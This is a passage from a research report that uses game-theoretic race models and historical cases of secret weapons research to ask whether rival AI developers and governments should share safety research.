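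This advice is in tension with the idea that rivals should exchange findings early and often. It is also hard to follow, because nobody knows where the turning point is for AI. A group that waited for a decisive result might wait too long, and it would miss out on whatever trust smaller exchanges could have built.

A later model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that risk compensation would offset only part of the benefit. It considers three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The laboratories devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, take 18 months to get through this period, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and presents them as assumptions.

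In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept devoting 50% of their computing power to capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising that share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

The two models differ largely because they give developers different choices. Gan's laboratories can speed up by small amounts, so a small safety gain makes them speed up only slightly. The states in the older model choose between a few versions of a technology, and a small safety gain can make them switch from one to the next. Real developers make both kinds of decision. They can change the computing power they give to research by a few per cent, but they either release an AI model or they don't. Risk compensation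 is probably more dangerous in release decisions, especially where fear of an accident is the main reason a developer holds back.

### Does sharing speed everyone up?

The condition for pacing gives one way to weigh Tomasik's objection that rivals who work separately are slower as well as less safe. If sharing raises full speed from 1 to some higher number *c*, the inequality becomes

λ ≥ (c − g) × (α − β).

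Sharing makes pacing easier only if it adds more to the speed of safety than to the top speed of capabilities. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and joint work speeds up both by 20%. The required hazard then rises from 5% to 6%, so pacing becomes harder even though safety still moves at the same fraction of full speed. To keep the required hazard at 5%, safety would have to speed up by 40%. Tomasik's worry is therefore serious when safety starts well behind, which is also when people are most eager to share.

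Gan's figures support the same conclusion. A common rule that delayed arrival by 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, about three times the reduction from making safety research 25% more productive. If working separately also delayed every laboratory by a year, it would reduce the risk more than sharing methods would. But secrecy alone is unlikely to cause such a long and uniform delay, and it would slow safety research too.

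One of Gan's results goes against the objection, and against the usual advice to share safety work and guard everything else. In the model, if every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings, the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. None can gain a commercial lead by going faster. Each laboratory's research also moves the whole group forward, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. A leak that only narrows a lead does not have this effect, because a laboratory can still gain by getting ahead.

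Publication in practice falls well short of that. Findings come out late, firms keep some private, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals. Delayed and partial sharing could easily speed everyone up without ending the contest, the outcome Tomasik had reason to fear.

His objection is much weaker against an exchange that covers only safety methods. But some safety techniques also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback. How far rivals can share safety methods without also sharing performance gains is a technical question, and the answer differs between lines of research.

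### Technology in exchange for restraint

Sharing technology can also be one side of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines one modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides much of that help.

In one model, two states build up knowledge of AI, and at some unknown point a discovery will be transformative and give its owner a lasting advantage. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under a bargain between them, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

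The leader is then certain to get the prize. The laggard receives a steady supply of useful technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents because only one of them is trying new things.

Paying the laggard in cash instead of sharing technology tends to fail. A laggard that has received one large payment can carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to be a threat, and the laggard can anticipate this. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

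Whether a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example with high stakes, both sides keep the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share. Higher stakes can make a deal possible across a wider range of gaps, because the leader has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it. But if ordinary AI advances along the way are profitable enough, no deal is possible at any gap, because each side wants to make those advances itself and keep the profits.

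That last condition is a problem for frontier AI, which already brings in a lot of money. The laggard must also accept that its rival will win. A government that regards defeat as a disaster would be hard to persuade, although in the model a laggard agrees once its chances of winning are low enough.

Stafford and Trager also expose a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal only once American victory is clear. By then the United States may have little reason to keep sharing, and China would have little reason to trust a promise to do so. On this reasoning, the United States should offer a deal while China can still threaten to race.

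Stafford and Trager's model leaves out spending on safety, and the bargain it describes is not joint safety research. They suggest only that if the laggard stopped competing, some of the pressure on the leader to cut corners would also ease. The bargain is mainly relevant to the worry that sharing strengthens a rival. Sharing does strengthen the rival, and the leader keeps its promise in this arrangement because the rival is stronger.

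### When better safety methods do not stop the race

In some models, the incentive to race depends little on how much anyone knows about safety. In a paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the industry is above or below a critical market size. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The paper's possible remedies are merging firms, regulating their resources, finding ways for them to commit to restraint, and introducing a cautious public competitor. These help only in some environments.

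A starker case comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals are close to building AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the second party gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

first to deploy = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

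second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

A party wants to go first as soon as the upper line is larger than the lower one. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the trigger is

V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

The severity of the disaster has no effect on when someone deploys. Better safety research raises *π*, which lowers the trigger. The table sets *I* to 1 and *D* to 10, and it sets *S* to zero for the first two columns of results.

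| Chance that the AI is safe | Value at which a party deploys | Value at which deploying breaks even | Share for the loser that would prevent premature deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 12.00 | 45% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 40% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.58 | 25% |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", where a party deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Better safety methods shrink this region a good deal but do not eliminate it. Whoever deploys does so a little sooner but with a much smaller chance of ruin, so safety research is still well worth having here.

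Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs so that developers don't deploy too early. The first is private liability, in which a developer posts money in advance and forfeits it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, which is impossible if the disaster is global ruin, though smaller deposits still help. The second is to share the prize. The last column gives the share that would make the parties wait until deployment benefited them jointly, and this share falls as the AI becomes safer. With better safety methods, the winner would therefore give up less in a prize-sharing agreement, which is an argument for doing the research first.

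Tan also expects verification to calm the early part of a race but cause trouble near the end, when a competitor that is behind can see that its rival is about to finish. He would therefore combine verification with prize sharing.

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption that if one party holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same risk, so waiting protects nobody. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, so holding back can reduce the chance of a disaster. If losing control would be harmful enough, a state in that model does best to pause even while its rival races. Tan's result is therefore best read as a warning about the last stage of a race between parties that no longer trust each other to hold back.

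Beliefs about a rival's safety standards can make that stage worse. Suppose each party thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. With the numbers in the table, the trigger falls from 1.25 to 0.625, because going first seems to protect the world from a more careless rival. If each puts the rival's chance at 70%, it would deploy an AI worth nothing to it just to go first. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the parties that fear the worst disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

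Whether rivals share what they learn makes a large difference here. A developer that improves its own methods and keeps them secret widens the gap between how safe it thinks it is and how safe it thinks its rival is. If it shares those methods and believes the rival uses them, the gap closes and the trigger rises back to 1.25.

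## Why early and why together: theories of timing and learning

The race models take states' and developers' beliefs about the danger as given, without explaining where those beliefs come from or how two rivals might come to share them. Political scientists have studied these questions mainly through nuclear weapons, and their work gives only qualified support to the *shared picture* step.

### How rival governments learn

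Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, set out the idea of nuclear learning in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). He found that the degree of learning differed across five parts of the American–Soviet relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the design of forces for deterrence.

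His later essay *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) describes this kind of learning as a gradual process in which new knowledge changes what governments take their interests to be, and therefore changes their policies. A government that finds its missiles inaccurate and builds better ones has changed only its means. If it concludes that nobody could win the war it was preparing for, it has changed its ends. The case for joint research depends mostly on changes in ends.

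The history in the later essay suggests that rivals don't have to study a danger together. Washington and Moscow each learned from their own tests and modelling what hydrogen bombs would do. The Soviet leader Khrushchev recalled that he couldn't sleep for several days after learning the facts, and then became convinced that his country could never use the weapons. The two governments separately came to similar views about false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cost and risk of the arms race. They reached agreements on the arms race itself only in the third decade of the nuclear age. It took until 1985 for Reagan and Gorbachev to jointly declare that nobody could win a nuclear war.

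So rivals can reach a shared understanding by learning separately. But this was easier with the hydrogen bomb, because everyone who tested one got roughly the same result. AI laboratories working separately may not reach the same conclusions. Nuclear learning was also slow, and it included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, from which Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew lessons about cooperation. Nye calls this kind of learning "lumpy". Waiting for a crisis to teach the same lessons about AI is a poor plan if the first serious crisis could be a disaster.

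### Experts who share an explanation

Governments mostly learn about technical dangers from experts. Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own country's interest is. In Haas's account, they need a description of how something works, such as what is happening to the ozone layer, rather than a guess about a rival's intentions. Experts can tell them where the national interest lies, or point out what matters and let them work it out. If experts in two countries explain the problem in the same way, their governments are more likely to adopt compatible policies. Experts who gain posts in ministries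 and international secretariats can make that influence last.

Haas cautions that the balance of power between states still largely decides how far governments follow the experts. One study in the same issue, on British and American planning for the postwar economy, suggests that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political dispute, but advanced AI is close to the centre of current political disputes.

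*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) describes a case closer to arms races. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders relied on theories and models to imagine one. A community of American strategists and scientists, made up of several factions with some common ground, supplied these. The US government adopted the community's ideas as a basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The process took at least eleven years, since the economist Thomas Schelling had published a concise statement of his theory of arms control in 1961.

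One side did most of the thinking and the other took it up later, helped by informal contacts such as the Pugwash conferences of scientists. A shared understanding therefore seems to require that ideas reach the other side, which open publication can achieve, but it doesn't require rivals to do the research together.

The AI field has some features of such a community. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Shared beliefs about causes are harder to find, because AI experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes communities that include diplomats and military strategists, and suggests that AI models could take part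 too. A government would then have to trust advice from a model its rival might have trained.

### What pooling evidence can and cannot do

An example invented for this report shows when it helps states to share evidence. States A and B each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Each would hold back if its estimate were above 20% and the other held back too. A then finds evidence that is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. B finds evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is not real as if it is.

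Updating means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A's evidence multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%. B's evidence multiplies them by one third, which gives 1 to 27, or about 4%. If A and B pool their evidence, and the two findings are independent, both get odds of 3 to 9, or 25%.

| Evidence | A alone | B alone | Both, after pooling | Effect of pooling |
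|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 for danger, 3 to 1 against | 50% | 4% | 25% | Both can hold back |
| 9 to 1 for danger, 9 to 1 against | 50% | 1% | 10% | A loses its reason for caution |

In the top row, A is worried without pooling but has no partner. Pooling raises B above 20% and keeps A above it, so restraint becomes possible. In the bottom row, the findings cancel out and both states return to their starting estimates. Without pooling, B would still have raced, but A, at 50%, might have pressed for talks or spent more on safety. With these starting points, pooling makes both states willing to hold back only if the evidence for danger is more than 2.25 times as strong as the evidence against it.

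People who are already sure of the danger can't count on joint research to frighten governments into caution, though they sometimes hope it will. If a government expects honest research to leave it more worried on average, it should be more worried already. But pooling research does make two governments' estimates move together, which matters when neither will hold back alone.

Pooling evidence can also help when A and B lean the same way. If each finds independent evidence that favors danger 2 to 1, each alone would put the probability of danger at only 18%, but together they would put it at 31%. If both ran the same test on the same model, the right figure is still 18%, and counting the result twice would alarm them needlessly.

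B must also believe A. Suppose A's test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. B suspects that A would announce an alarm after half of all reassuring results, to slow B down. An announced alarm is then only about 1.7 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so it raises B's estimate from 4% to 6%, rather than to the 25% it would reach if B trusted A. B would not have this doubt if it had helped to run the test.

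 Mutual suspicion makes a jointly run test worth much more than a published one.

### Reasons to start early

While neither side knows who will win, both have something to gain from insuring against defeat. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works this out for a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources. Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each government cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the gamble is then worth no more than a guaranteed 100 units, and an even split would give each side 5,000. If *p* is one side's chance of winning,

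gain from a deal = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

The two subtracted terms are the least that each side would accept.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share the favourite would accept | Gain from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble until the favourite's chance of winning passes about 92%. Waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the current odds, because a shift away from even odds lowers the gain more than an equal shift towards them raises it.

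The result depends heavily on that attitude to risk. If the governments simply wanted as many units as possible, they would gain nothing from a deal. Forethought is writing about dividing resources, but similar reasoning applies to safety research. Before anyone knows who will win, either government might lose, so each would like the winner to have good safety methods, provided it thinks a rival's safe victory is better than a disaster.

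An early start also leaves more rounds in which each side can reward or punish the other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this in *To regulate or not*, where teams copy whatever strategy earns more. In each round, a team either takes precautions at a cost of 1 or skips them and works 1.5 times as fast. Teams share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish all the rounds wins 10,000. A team that always skips precautions loses everything with probability *p*. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and reciprocators take them in the first round and then copy the other team's last move.

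When the prize is near, it swamps the market income. Call the prize per round 1 and the speed of a reckless team *s*. Two careful teams get 1/2 each, and a careful team gets nothing against a reckless one. A reckless team gets s × (1 − p) against a careful team and half that against another reckless team. Care spreads if it earns more in an evenly mixed population:

1/2 + 0 > 1.5 × s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

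With *s* at 1.5, the risk has to exceed 78% before the teams take care. They would all be better off taking care at any risk above 33%, so when the risk is between 33% and 78%, they race even though it leaves them all worse off.

Reciprocity hardly helps in that situation, but it helps a lot when the prize is distant. The table shows the paper's payoffs for a case in which nobody catches teams that skip precautions.

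| Rounds to the prize | Prize per round | Unconditional care spreads at a risk above | Reciprocal care spreads at a risk above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 78% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 68% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 64% | 25% |

Retaliation cuts into a reckless team's market income but can't take back its head start on the prize. With a million rounds to go, the market income is nearly all that matters. (Han and colleagues call the near-prize case "early", meaning that the winner emerges early.)

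The payoffs slightly favor reciprocity because they leave out the risk of disaster when a reciprocator retaliates by skipping precautions. Including that risk would make the bottom-right figure 50%, still well below 64%. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), notes that its results differ from those of the usual repeated-game models, in which direct reciprocity sustains cooperation, and concludes that the race needs additional measures. Extra teams increase the danger when the prize is near, because a single reckless team can beat many careful ones.

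Some proposals divide cooperation into stages to create more rounds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China begin by monitoring AI and sharing information, then add secure channels, advance notice of large training runs and shared research infrastructure before making a formal agreement. Each stage lets each country see whether the other keeps its word, but completing all four stages takes time.

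Early research is also less likely to be secret. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik thought it likely that governments would take control of AI development. If they do, American and Chinese scientists who now publish together will probably need permission to continue. Secrecy can even stop officials in the same government from learning from each other. Nye recounts that early in the American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms, Soviet officers complained that the Americans kept discussing sensitive military information in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians.

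### The case for waiting

Research that starts too early may study the wrong systems. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in an exchange under Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post drafted in 2017. Hanson argued that people should be tempted to wait if they will know much more later and can grow their resources by saving them. A few people should keep watch in the meantime. In his view, researchers can do a lot of useful work on concrete variations once they can see what form the relevant systems take. He made an exception for "foom", a sudden takeover by a single AI, which would give little warning.

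Dai replied that saving money does not create researchers, that skilled people were already scarcer than funds, and that some of the problems were philosophical and might take a century. Another commenter compared the task to inventing general relativity, which fifty Einsteins would not have done fifty times as fast. Hanson thought total effort mattered more than time, and that AGI wasn't remotely close.

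That last judgment no longer holds. Researchers now have powerful systems to study, so by his own standard they have plenty of useful work to do. His objection still applies to dangers that only much stronger models would pose.

The history of nuclear strategy suggests that early work can be partly right. In 1946, Bernard Brodie and his colleagues concluded that deterring war was the only rational use of nuclear weapons, and that a larger arsenal would not guarantee an advantage. They assumed that bombs would stay scarce, and the hydrogen bomb upset that assumption within a decade. But Nye notes that the basic idea still underlies French and Chinese strategy. He also says that later strategists built elaborate theories on very little evidence and came to treat them as reality. Rivals who share a wrong early theory can all make the same mistake, whereas separate teams have some chance of catching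 it.

### Talk of a race and promises that may not last

Another worry is that discussing a race could start one. A friend raised this with Tomasik, who quotes a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first.

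Tomasik thought the risk of talking about an AI arms race was small. Films had already spread the idea of very powerful AI, and governments cannot design verification for a technology they don't understand. He also thought people could promote international cooperation on other grounds if talk of a race proved harmful. By late 2026 the race is no secret, so silence would achieve little. The West Point discussion is still a problem for the idea that a shared picture of the danger leads to cooperation, because its participants accepted that AI was dangerous and took this as a reason to go first. Joint research would also have to change what they believed about their rival.

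Even if early talks succeed, states may not keep their promises. An essay from Forethought points out that a state loses its reason to honour a deal once it is confident that breaking it would let it take nearly everything. Sanctions and a bad reputation don't deter a state that expects to dominate everyone else. The essay considers several remedies, including having both sides grow at the same pace so that no single betrayal is decisive, and handing enforcement to AI systems that both sides have inspected. Another remedy is a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if both sides know when a deal will expire, they may race to be in the stronger position by that date.

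Parties may also agree only to limits that require no sacrifice. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time.

Shared research is less exposed to this problem than a promise is. If a rival leaves a joint programme, both sides keep what they have already learned, but they lose their ties and the flow of new findings.

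### Whether late 2026 is still early

Diplomacy on AI is at a very early stage by the timeline of nuclear arms control. AI was first on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, according to Bucknall and colleagues. If governments took as long as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons, they would begin to agree on the AI race itself in the mid-2040s.

How well reciprocity works depends less on how many years remain than on how the prize, divided by the number of remaining rounds, compares with the income from each round. AI companies already earn a lot from ordinary products, so they have something to lose if rivals retaliate. A government that expects a decisive military advantage within a few years is closer to the top row of Han and colleagues' table, where retaliation has little effect.

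There is probably still time to reach an agreement before it becomes clear who will lead. Forethought's even split appeals to both sides until one has a 92% chance of winning, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence now. Secrecy, however, has already begun to set in. Scientists in both countries can still publish safety work together, but developers have models that outsiders cannot examine.

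## Historical cases of secret, separate research

The race models provide little insight into rivals who misjudge each other, but there is some historical evidence. In at least three cases, historians can compare what a state believed about a rival's secret research with what the rival was doing.

### The German bomb

By the start of the Second World War, physicists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began lobbying the American government in 1939 to work on one. President Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in December 1941, partly for fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

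That same month, the war began to go badly for Germany, and the army told its uranium physicists that it could justify their work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. In February 1942 an army review found that the work would not soon affect the war, and the army handed the project to the education ministry. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstruct this decision from German reports captured by the Americans. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

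The United States spent about three years racing Germany to build an atomic bomb after Germany had largely given up. Secrecy kept the Americans from knowing this, but openness was hardly an option because the two countries were at war. Washington would have been foolish to believe a German announcement that the army had lost interest.

The project continued after the German threat ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no significant bomb programme, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and they dropped two on Japan in August. Japan's own programme had made little progress, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). By July 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wanted to make any cooperation on the bomb conditional on the Soviet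 regime liberalising. A false belief about Germany's programme had helped to start the project, but the project had acquired other purposes by the time the truth came out.

The physicists also had to judge a danger to everyone on Earth. At secret meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller realised that a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. According to Stafford and colleagues, his calculations were flawed, but the physicists remained worried until the test, which they carried out anyway. Teller and two colleagues set out the case against ignition in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the test, but still recommended further work.

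The physicists were right that the air would not burn, so secrecy did no harm in this case. But it meant that no outsider could check their reasoning, and that one side in a war decided for everyone what chance of ending life was acceptable. Nobody can say whether they would have waited for a better calculation in peacetime.

### The failure of international control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating over its control during the war. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. His memorandum called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how these would work. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had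 made a good impression, but the president now suspected him of being a security risk.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They thought other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

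Groves was so confident partly because he was secretly trying to gain control of the world's uranium supply. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but Groves's rules about who could discuss what kept them from debating this properly, and President Truman came to believe the American monopoly would last. This is Zaidi and Dafoe's best evidence that secrecy worsened the arms race, because a government that expects to be the only one with a weapon for twenty years has little reason to negotiate it away. Because of the same rules, the Americans also misjudged their own strength. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

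The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, was nonetheless a serious American proposal for sharing control. It would have given an international authority ownership of the world's uranium and of every dangerous plant. The authority would have run its own laboratories, including for weapons research, and spread its facilities across countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement broke down. The plan relied on a method of making reactor fuel useless for bombs, but the method turned out not to work. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US energy department, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union.

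Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added enforcement to it. His version would have punished violators swiftly, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and begun with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs. Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing a ban that would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

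Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the first stage of Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Inspectors might also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. The weaker side can therefore have good reasons for secrecy even when it fully understands its rival, which is a problem for any scheme that requires it to open its laboratories.

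#### Spies and a published report

American secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the project, and others passed information to the Soviets. When news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, American support for international control fell sharply. Historians disagree about how much the espionage affected policy. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that it undermined trust, and Gregg Herken for the opposite view.

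In August 1945 the Americans also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had approved the report because he believed it would be of little use to Moscow. He later had a passage about a reactor problem cut from the second edition, but Soviet readers found the passage by comparing the two editions. Publishing these methods helped Soviet engineers, and there is no sign that it won any trust.

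#### Whether Bohr's approach could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to establish international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 "overdetermined". They doubt that better informed or more open policymaking would have changed the outcome, because the obstacles were too large. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, Stalin wanted one, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state.

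Cables from Stalin's papers show that in November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. But the Wilson Center's introduction to the cables, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that this does not show that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. The Americans had been attacking the Soviet position for not addressing control, and in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

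This evidence mostly concerns the period after Hiroshima, but Bohr wanted to approach Moscow a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe list some changes that might have made control possible, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power, or leaders who looked much further ahead, but they do not include an earlier approach to Moscow. Stalin would have learned little about the bomb from such an approach because his spies were already informing him, though he might have learned something about American intentions. The later talks might have been less bitter. It is still hard to believe that they would have produced international control, because Stalin opposed foreign inspectors and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets.

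### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a short history from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Four months later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets dropped both from the final text.

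The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under civilian cover. The West learned the full scale of the program only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, told biological weapons scientists that they were in a race with the United States. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, all of whom had to attend KGB briefings. The briefers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found this crude, but Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may well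 have believed it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were turning into cancer institutes, and complained that the visit was superficial.

American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, fed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a hidden programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, call this deception "a horrendous mistake". According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of that book, they think the deception may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

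There are good reasons to doubt that this belief drove the expansion. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. The heads of Soviet intelligence saw the raw reports, and Zilinskas thinks they must have known that the Americans had stopped. None of the Politburo documents available to historians mentions the American deception, and no Soviet informant had heard of it. If the belief did drive the expansion, this would be an almost perfect example of secrecy causing a race, since the Americans had stopped.

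The programme's promoters also had their own motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that officials would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, had to answer colleagues who thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. The claim that the Americans had a hidden programme helped both men make their case, and few people in Moscow had the information to refute it.

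The belief probably made the expansion easier to approve and staff, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have wanted it anyway. Inspections might have made their argument harder to sustain, but would not have solved the problem completely, since Soviet officials lied about what they saw even after reciprocal visits began in 1991. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine what the weapons were for or whom the Soviet Union meant to use them against, and the important archives remain closed.

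Open American publications also failed to reassure the Soviet side. In 1970 an American military journal ran an article on weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers took it for official policy, because such an article would have needed official approval in their own country. The designers of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs seem to have copied an American one from declassified documents.

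### The graphite that Germany gave up

The best historical argument for secrecy concerns how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which nobody knew in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices at the time were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce.

In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked them not to publish. He later recalled that Fermi lost his temper at the idea, but the physicists kept the result to themselves.

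In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and measured a neutron absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of it, measured how much the ash absorbed, and estimated the value for carbon itself at about 7.5, give or take 1. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe decided that carbon would not work as a moderator, and the German physicists turned to heavy water and never got a reactor to work. If Fermi had published his figure for carbon, Bothe might have realised that an impurity in his sample was absorbing neutrons.

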